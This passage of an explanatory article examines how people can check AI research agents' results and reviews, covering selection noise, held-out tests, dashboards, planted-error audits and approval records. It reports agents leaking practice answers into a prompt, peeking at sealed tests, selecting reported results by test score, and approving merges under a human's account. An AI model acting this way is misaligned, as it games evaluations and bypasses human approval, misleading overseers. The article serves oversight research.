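better than it is. Run 47's lead of 1.3 points is almost exactly what she should expect if the agents achieved nothing. With 10 runs, the best would look 0.77 points too good, and with 1,000 runs 1.62 points. This is why she needs to know how many runs produced a score, including those an agent later dropped.

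A timeline of the best score so far would look encouraging too, even if all the runs were equally good, because the line can never go down. The second run would have a one in two chance of beating the first, the third a one in three chance of beating both, and so on. Over 100 runs, these chances add up to about four new records after the first run, and each would look like an improvement.

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch is an agent that adjusts the training code and settings of a much smaller model (Fortune, 2026). It keeps a change if the score improves. In a Hacker News thread started by simonpure, a commenter pointed out that the last "kept improvement" in the project's plot was a change of random seed from 42 to 137.

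Noise can also mislead the people who evaluate research systems. To test whether AlphaLab's shared notes helped, Hogan and colleagues ran one campaign without them. Its best model had a prediction error of 0.994, compared with 0.970 for the main campaign, so the notes seemed to reduce the error. But the team also ran the full system five times from identical inputs. The best error in each run ranged from 0.964 to 1.020 and averaged 0.994, so the campaign without notes was no worse than an average campaign with them.

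### Repeating the leaders

Now suppose one of the researcher's 100 runs really is a full point better than the others. With the same noise, it would top the list only about 32% of the time but be among the first ten about 75% of the time. She could have the agents repeat each of the ten leaders four times with new random seeds, and rank them by the average of the new scores alone. Those 40 extra runs would raise her chance of choosing the right one to about 74%.

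| | Lead over run 12 in the first run | Average lead in four repeats | Lead on held-out emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Run 47** | 1.3 points | 0.2 points | Not tested |
| **Run 83** | 1.1 points | 1.0 points | 0.9 points |

The first run's score should stay in a separate column, because luck in that score put the run among the leaders. If the average included it, run 47 would appear to lead by about 0.4 points instead of 0.2. Even the new averages slightly overstate the score of whichever run comes first, since she is again picking the highest of ten.

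Current trackers can display repeats, but not always in the most useful place. Weights & Biases' *Group runs into experiments* describes graphs that show the average of a group of runs as a line and the variation as shading. But in an undated *Feature Request*, a user complains that a grouped table gives the average without the standard deviation. Grouping runs also removes the baseline run's distinct appearance.

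A column headed "±0.5" is ambiguous unless the dashboard also shows what varied. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that retraining the same model with different seeds produced about twice as much variation as the usual error bar, which reflects only the choice of test questions. The noise can be large compared with the gains people are looking for. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) cites a study that ran unchanged code 693 times and estimated that checking changes with a single seed would make about one in seven useless changes look like an improvement.

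### Keeping some emails out of the search

If the agents compare all their runs on the same 1,000 emails, they may find settings that happen to suit those emails in particular. Repeating a run with new seeds won't reveal this, because every repeat will benefit in the same way. To detect it, the researcher needs a held-out test, a set of emails that weren't used to choose the run.

A score used to choose between versions overstates held-out accuracy much more when it is based on few questions. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had models rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored better. The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on held-out questions when the search used 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it used 256.

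Larger validation sets seem much safer. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had research agents work on eight datasets, most with validation sets of 5,000 to 50,000 examples. The agents showed little sign of overfitting when they saw only their scores. When they could read the validation data and were told to maximise the score by any means, 38 of 102 intermediate results were more than 10% better on that data than on held-out data. The dashboard should therefore record both the number of validation emails and whether the agent could open them.

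Choosing by validation score can also miss a better run. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), agents made several independent attempts at machine-learning competitions. The attempts with the best validation scores reached an average percentile of 64 on the test, compared with 71 for the attempts that did best on the test itself. Some of that gap is luck, because picking the highest test score also means choosing from noisy results.

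The held-out test has to be large enough to measure the gain in question. Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh questions removed the exaggeration on average, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points, which would be too imprecise to confirm a one-point gain. If, on 6% of emails, one of runs 83 and 12 gets the topic right and the other gets it wrong, a test of 5,000 emails measures the difference in their accuracy with a standard error of about 0.35 points. A lead of 0.9 points would then be fairly convincing.

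Agents shouldn't see the held-out scores while they are searching. Luo and colleagues found that both systems they studied used test results when deciding which experiments to report, which makes the test part of the search. The researcher could hide that column of scores until she has chosen a run, and have the dashboard count each use of the held-out emails.

### Looking up facts with AgentGUI

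In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better display helps people understand what a research agent did. AgentGUI shows each agent as a worker at a desk in a pixel-art office. Users can open a desk to see a feed of the agent's actions, a chart of how it spent its time, its terminal output and its files. They can also interrupt the agent with a message.

Eight participants compared AgentGUI with Hermes Dashboard, the standard viewer for the open-source agent Hermes. The study used four traces from two research tasks: training a model to classify medical images and improving a prompt for answering medical questions. Each participant studied one trace from each task, one in each interface, and answered 14 or 15 questions about each trace. Half started with AgentGUI. Participants had five minutes to explore each interface, and the quiz included hints about where to find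 the information.

| | Hermes Dashboard | AgentGUI |
|---|---|---|
| **Average time per question** | 145 s | 90 s |
| **Questions answered correctly** | 80% | 93% |

The speed difference is fairly convincing for such a small study (p = 0.023). For questions about how the agent spent its time, all eight participants must have been faster with AgentGUI, because the reported p-value of 0.008 is the lowest this test can give with eight people. Participants also reported significantly less mental demand, effort and frustration.

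The gain in accuracy is less certain. One participant answered only 50% of the questions correctly with the dashboard. Without that score, the dashboard's average would be about 84%, and the gap would shrink from 13 points to about 9. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this participant's influence. They also removed one question that had no correct answer and accepted additional answers to two others.

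Even with the faster interface, a full set of questions takes about 22 minutes at 90 seconds each, compared with about 35 minutes with the dashboard. That is a lot of time, given that the agents took only 19 to 40 minutes to do the work.

The study tested how well people could look up facts about the agent's overall activity, use of time, files, terminal commands and debugging. It did not test whether they could judge if an experiment was valid. Someone could correctly find the final prompt and the time the agent spent on it without noticing that the prompt was useless.

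In one of the traces, the agent wrote the answers to the practice questions into its prompt, against its instructions. It scored 100% on those questions but 42% on the real test. In the other trace for that task, the agent noticed that it was starting to do the same and rewrote the prompt, which then scored 40% on the practice questions and 45% on the test. A leaderboard based on practice scores would have put the invalid run far ahead. In a third trace, an agent scored its model on the sealed test twice. A useful follow-up would be to ask people which of the four results they would accept.

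### An audit that counted files

AgentGUI can also have a second AI model audit an agent's work. The auditor turns the task into a list of criteria, looks for evidence in the trace and files, and sends the agent back to work if something is missing. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, small models had to search 98 files of an invented patient record and produce 15 files in response. Each of the four models made 50 attempts:

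| Size of the working model | Completed before the audit | Completed after one audit |
|---|---|---|
| **0.8 billion parameters** | 10% | 26% |
| **2 billion** | 54% | 70% |
| **4 billion** | 44% | 78% |
| **9 billion** | 92% | 98% |

The audits produced more files while using less than 1% of the tokens. But the scoring program checked only whether the files existed, so a file with the wrong blood pressure in it would have counted as complete. Much of the 4-billion-parameter model's gain may have come from correcting file paths that the sandbox had rejected.

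The experiment also didn't include agents that got a second try without an audit, or with just a list of missing files, which a few lines of ordinary code could produce. The audit might confirm for the researcher that all 100 runs have a results file, but this experiment gives her no reason to trust the audit's assessment of run 47.

### Evidence from laboratories

Hogan and colleagues, drawing on their experience with longer campaigns, estimate that about one campaign in five would benefit from a person redirecting it. They also estimate that a brief check every 15 to 20 experiments, or two or three checks in a campaign of 50, is enough to catch a search that has gone off course. However, they ran their reported campaigns without human guidance, and they say they haven't yet done the controlled experiments needed to measure its effect. Their estimate also concerns unproductive searches.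 A person who glances at the dashboard to see whether progress has stalled may not notice that the leading score comes from a ten-case trial.

Physical laboratories add the risk of wasting materials or damaging equipment. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an interface for supervising an agent in a chemistry laboratory, with a switch that controls whether the agent can act and an emergency stop. People can inspect the records without starting a conversation with the agent. In the interactive evaluation, the agent chose samples and received measurements the laboratory had made earlier, instead of using the real instrument. The evaluation tested whether the software and the agent's decisions work, but not whether a chemist would notice a badly designed experiment.

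The week-long trial of Atlas, the tree display for research runs, came closer to everyday use. Atlas helped one researcher find an error, but nobody counted the errors people missed. AlphaLab and AgentGUI don't provide that count either, so their results can't show how many invalid runs researchers would accept from a dashboard.

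## How can one test whether a design hides errors?

The direct way to test whether a design hides errors is to plant errors in the agent's work and compare how many of them reviewers catch with the old design and with the new one. This is fairly simple to set up, but it needs far more judgments from reviewers than most studies of agent interfaces have collected. Records from everyday work are easier to get and can expose careless review, but they can't confirm that reviewers were careful.

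### The same errors in two interfaces

Suppose the researcher's team wants to replace the agent's usual pull request note with a summary that lists the choices the agent made that nobody requested. The team takes 16 finished pull requests and makes a second version of each, with one error added on purpose. One has a halved batch size, another has a scoring rule that accepts wrong topics, and another has a test that can never fail. The team keeps all the pull requests in a copy of the project, so approving a bad one does no damage.

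Each reviewer judges eight pull requests with the note and eight with the summary. Half of each set are faulty, and nobody sees both versions of the same pull request. Across reviewers, every version appears equally often with each interface. Otherwise, one interface could be tested on easier errors than the other.

| Measure | How to take it | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Catch rate** | Count an error only if the reviewer points to it | A rejection for some other reason counts as a catch |
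| **False alarms** | Count the sound pull requests that reviewers reject | Someone who rejects everything gets a perfect score |
| **Time** | Measure from opening the pull request to the verdict | A better catch rate may come only from slower reading |
| **Workload** | Give the NASA-TLX after each set of eight | People may abandon a tiring design later |
| **Confidence** | Ask with every verdict, and compare right verdicts with wrong ones | False confidence goes unnoticed |

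The catch rate can mislead if the team ignores false alarms. Suppose the summary raises the catch rate from 50% to 70% but also raises the false-alarm rate from 10% to 30%. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse such judgments, converts each rate to a position on a normal curve and subtracts the false-alarm value from the catch value. The result, called *d*′, measures how well people tell faulty work from sound work. Here it falls from 1.28 to 1.05, so the reviewers have become more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart.

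The software should write the summaries as it would in everyday use, with no hint about where the errors are. The team should then separate the errors that the summaries mention from those they leave out. Suppose reviewers using the summary catch 90% of the errors it mentions but only 20% of the others, because they have stopped reading the diff. If the summary mentions 60% of the errors, the overall catch rate is 62%. If it mentions 30%, the rate is 41%, below the 50% that reviewers catch with the note. In this example, the summary is better than the note only if it mentions more than about 43% of the errors.

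The team should repeat the test with new errors after a few months of normal use, when reviewers are used to the summary and may have learned to trust it.

### How many judgments are enough?

A small study can easily miss a large improvement. The usual formula for comparing two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, whose average is *p*, gives the number of judgments needed with each interface:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

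The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). For a rise from 50% to 70%, this is

(1.36 + 0.57)² / 0.2² ≈ 93

Only judgments of faulty work count towards the 93, so the team needs sound pull requests on top of that.

| What the team wants to show | Faulty items judged per interface |
|---|---|
| **The catch rate rises from 50% to 80%** | 39 |
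| **It rises from 50% to 70%** | 93 |
| **It rises from 50% to 60%** | 388 |
| **It stays within 10 points of the old rate of 50%** | 393 |

For a design meant to save effort, the last row is usually the relevant one. The team needs evidence that reviewers don't catch many fewer errors than before, even if they don't catch more. A small study that finds "no significant difference" doesn't provide that evidence. The 12-person study of summaries with linked lists had 24 wrong answers per interface, so it had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting even a rise from 50% to 70% in the share caught.

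The formula also assumes that the judgments are independent, but a careful reviewer will do well on many items. If each person judges four faulty items and the correlation between one person's results is 0.2, the number of judgments needed is multiplied by 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6. The team would then need 149 judgments, or 38 people, per interface. It would need fewer if everyone used both interfaces, because each person would serve as their own comparison.

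Adding reviewers doesn't make up for testing too few errors. If a hundred people all review the same error, such as a halved batch size, their results provide good evidence about that error but very little about any other.

### 71 silent defects

The most detailed recent test with seeded errors, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), studied how people check code, not which interface is better. The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Then 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the supplied checks and included a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained a silent defect. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

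Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. In one task, adding up customers' charges, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and nine of 12 people fixed the defect. In another, merging overlapping class times, the code also merged back-to-back classes, and only one of 12 fixed it. If a study had tested one interface with the refund task and another with the class-time task, it would have found a 67-point difference even if the interfaces were identical.

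Participants' confidence did not indicate whether the defect remained. In 34 of the 43 cases where it remained, the participant rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most participants did something that looked like checking:

| How far the check got | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| **Some check beyond the required one** | 65 |
| **A check aimed at a risk in this particular task** | 40 |
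| **Evidence that exposed the defect** | 35 |
| **The participant recognised the defect** | 30 |
| **The participant fixed it** | 26 |

Two more participants fixed a defect without a targeted check. In 23 cases, participants ran only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. For the refunds, a useful test would have been a charge followed by an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. In five cases, participants had the evidence but didn't realize what it meant.

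Continued interaction can therefore hide inattention. One interviewee described long exchanges that consisted mostly of "yes", "no" and requests to fix whatever hadn't worked. In the experiment, people who fixed a silent defect spent 62% of the task not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43% for those who missed it. Those who fixed it also took longer, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. A dashboard that ranked reviewers by clicks and messages could therefore give careful reviewers the lowest rank.

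Stakes and time pressure seem to matter too, but the evidence comes from interviews. One person admitted to caring less about quality when rushing, and another wouldn't use AI output directly for high-priority work. After the experiment, a participant said the tasks had felt low-stakes and not worth more effort. Dissanayake and colleagues didn't vary the stakes or the deadlines, so the size of either effect is unknown. The researcher's team could measure the effect of time pressure by giving a random half of the reviewers a deadline.

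Two other results affect how to run such tests. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it's only suggestive. Participants also fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but feedback may also work as training, and discovering a planted error may make reviewers more careful with the next item. The team should therefore space the planted errors out and withhold the results until the end.

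The tasks were short laboratory exercises with defects chosen for the study, so 39% is a poor estimate of what professional reviewers catch. The high confidence in code that was still wrong is more likely to carry over to professional review, since it matches the linked-list result.

### What approval records leave out

A company can't run an experiment every week, but it already has records of what reviewers do.

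| Signal | What it can expose | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **Rejections** | Reviewers who never refuse anything | A good agent deserves few rejections, and people also reject sound work |
| **Edits** | Whether people engage with what the agent proposes | Many edits express a preference and correct no error |
| **Time to approve** | Approvals too quick for anyone to have read the change | A pull request can sit open during lunch |
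| **Later reversals** | Errors that caused visible trouble | Nobody reverses an error that nobody notices |

The rate of reversals can stay flat while review becomes less thorough, even though it looks like the most objective signal. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out to double its output with AI. Each reviewer's load roughly doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet the rates of reversals and of fixes after merging didn't rise. Perhaps the code was good, automated reviewers caught the errors, or some errors are still there. An error like the halved batch size would never cause a reversal, because it doesn't break anything.

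Approval times are similarly hard to interpret. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, projects merged agents' pull requests faster than people's in every month studied, even as they reviewed more of them. Reviewers may have read less carefully, or the changes may have been simpler.

Sometimes a record doesn't show whether a person was involved. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026), the technical lead of a financial software startup, examined the company's pull requests. From 3 October 2026, all 263 merges into the main code (excluding routine bot updates) had an approval from an account other than the author's. But for 71 of them, an agent had submitted the only such approval, using Manji's account. In some of these cases the agent was passing on Manji's decision and in others it made the decision itself, but nobody recorded which.

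The other approvals are also hard to interpret. One engineer at the startup had agents read the diff and draft the review, then checked their findings and decided whether to approve. The same engineer approved two pull requests on the condition that someone fix a misleading figure before merging. Both were merged without the fix. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals, so a count of rejections would miss both objections.

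*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies take a random sample of agents' work and record when each defect was found (during review, before release or after release) and how serious it was. This is much more useful than counting reversals, but it still overstates the catch rate. If reviewers find eight defects, users later find two and another ten remain undiscovered, the catch rate appears to be 80% when it is really 40%.

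Planting errors in everyday work avoids that problem, because the team knows how many there are. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) suggest combining planted errors with the other signals. Under their scheme, a bank can't describe an agent as supervised step by step just because its settings require approval; the logs must also show that reviewers take time and sometimes edit or refuse proposals. The bank would also occasionally insert harmless wrong proposals, intercept any that a reviewer approves, and count how many the reviewers catch. Anthropic used much the same method to measure how often its 1,053 testers approved dangerous commands.

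This kind of test can take months. Suppose ten people each review ten pull requests a day, and one pull request in 50 contains a planted error. The team collects two judgments on planted errors a day, so it needs 93 working days to get 93 for each of two interfaces. Planting errors more often would be quicker, but it would waste more of the reviewers' time and make them more alert than usual.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, support testing reviewers with planted errors but warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may start trying to score well rather than review well. A reviewer who knows they are judged on approval times can wait before clicking. Telling reviewers that the tests exist, and reporting results only for the team, would reduce the incentive to do that.

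### Does supervising agents wear away the skill it needs?

Mitchell and colleagues mainly argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce more than a person can follow and cause approval fatigue, so people take shortcuts, such as trusting code because it passes its tests. Meanwhile, their own skills fade, as Bainbridge warned. Companies may then make matters worse by training agents on people's approvals, which rewards output that reads smoothly if that is what tired reviewers approve.

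Each link has some support, but nobody seems to have tested the whole chain. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned a programming library with AI help understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. This is good evidence about people learning something new, but weaker evidence that experts lose skill by reviewing. Another study found lower recall and mental engagement among people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is very different from checking a pull request. Evidence about supervising agents comes mostly from interviews. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* felt distant from code they hadn't written and found even simple problems in it harder to fix.

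One objection is that nobody should check everything. A developer in the same interviews was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype, and Dissanayake and colleagues accept that light checking may be reasonable when little is at stake. In the *Hedwig* (2026) survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones, although 13 worried about subtle bugs getting past review. In Turan's simulation, sending a tired reviewer more requests let more dangerous actions through.

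Mitchell and colleagues also want to save people's attention for decisions that need human judgment. But people may not be able to tell in advance which work is safe to skim, since the halved batch size looked like a technical detail. They also need enough practice to stay good at the reviews they still do. Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest that people regularly do some of the work without AI, take breaks, and rotate between tasks.

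They reject the idea that people will simply adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for someone to judge, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise. Agents are also changing quickly. These are reasons to doubt that adaptation will be enough, but they don't show that skills are declining.

The repeated test could help settle this if reviewers also judge some faulty code without AI help, once at the start and again after several months. If they catch fewer errors both with and without the interface, they have probably lost skill, and more practice would help. If they do as well as before on their own but worse with the interface, they have probably stopped paying attention, and a different design would help. A comparison group that uses agents less would help rule out other causes, such as boredom with the test.

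Bodkin and colleagues propose a direct test of understanding, in which independent auditors would pick a piece of AI research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI, as in a thesis defence. If they couldn't, work that depended on it would stop until they could. An auditor might ask why the email sorter's accuracy fell by seven points, and a researcher who had read only the agent's note would probably blame the bug. The proposal is untested, and someone who understands a project well can still miss one line in a diff.

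### Committing to an answer first

Cognitive forcing is meant to keep people thinking by making them do some of the work before they can rely on the AI. For example, they may have to give their own answer first or respond to a question about the AI's plan.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran the original experiment with AI advice and analysed results from 199 people. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to decide first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

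The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove, and how they responded when the AI was wrong about it:

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Followed the wrong advice** | – | 64% | 48% |
| **Right when the AI was wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **Right overall** | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing clearly reduced overreliance, but even with it, people given wrong advice did much worse than those who had no AI. It also made no real difference to overall performance. The averages imply that people were right about 72% of the time when they saw correct advice immediately and 67% with forcing, so a small loss on correct advice probably offset the gain on wrong advice. If those rough figures held elsewhere, forcing would reduce the total number of correct answers whenever the AI was wrong less than about a fifth of the time. It could still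 be worthwhile where missing an error does far more harm than doubting correct advice.

People found the forcing designs more complex. They rated their wish to use the system often at 3.62 out of 5 with forcing designs and 3.78 with immediate advice, a difference that could be due to chance. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, the difference was larger (3.44 versus 3.75) and statistically significant, even though they benefited most from forcing. People generally handled wrong advice best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so choosing a design by satisfaction survey would tend to lead to the wrong choice.

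A later test more closely resembled how people supervise agents. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to consider what would happen if the most important step changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

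People accepted faulty work least often with the question about assumptions and most often with the what-if question, a statistically significant difference. But neither rate differed significantly from the rate with no question. In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of an accurate judgment were 55% lower with the assumptions question than with none. Because the two analyses conflict, they are weak evidence that the assumptions question helps. The questions added no measurable workload, and participants rated the what-if question as more helpful.

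The AI in that experiment wrote text but took no actions. Nobody seems to have published a similar test with a working coding agent, but the method would be easy to adapt. Before showing the researcher the 84%, the software could prompt her to write down what would make the two runs impossible to compare. If she wrote "different training settings", she would have a good reason to look for the changed batch size.

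Asking this about every pull request would soon become a nuisance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues against applying the same friction everywhere, and warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless text to get past it. The team could ask the question only about results that other people will rely on, then compare the catch rate and the written answers in the first week with those three months later. If the answers have shrunk to "looks fine" and the catch rate has returned to its original level, the question is taking up time without helping.
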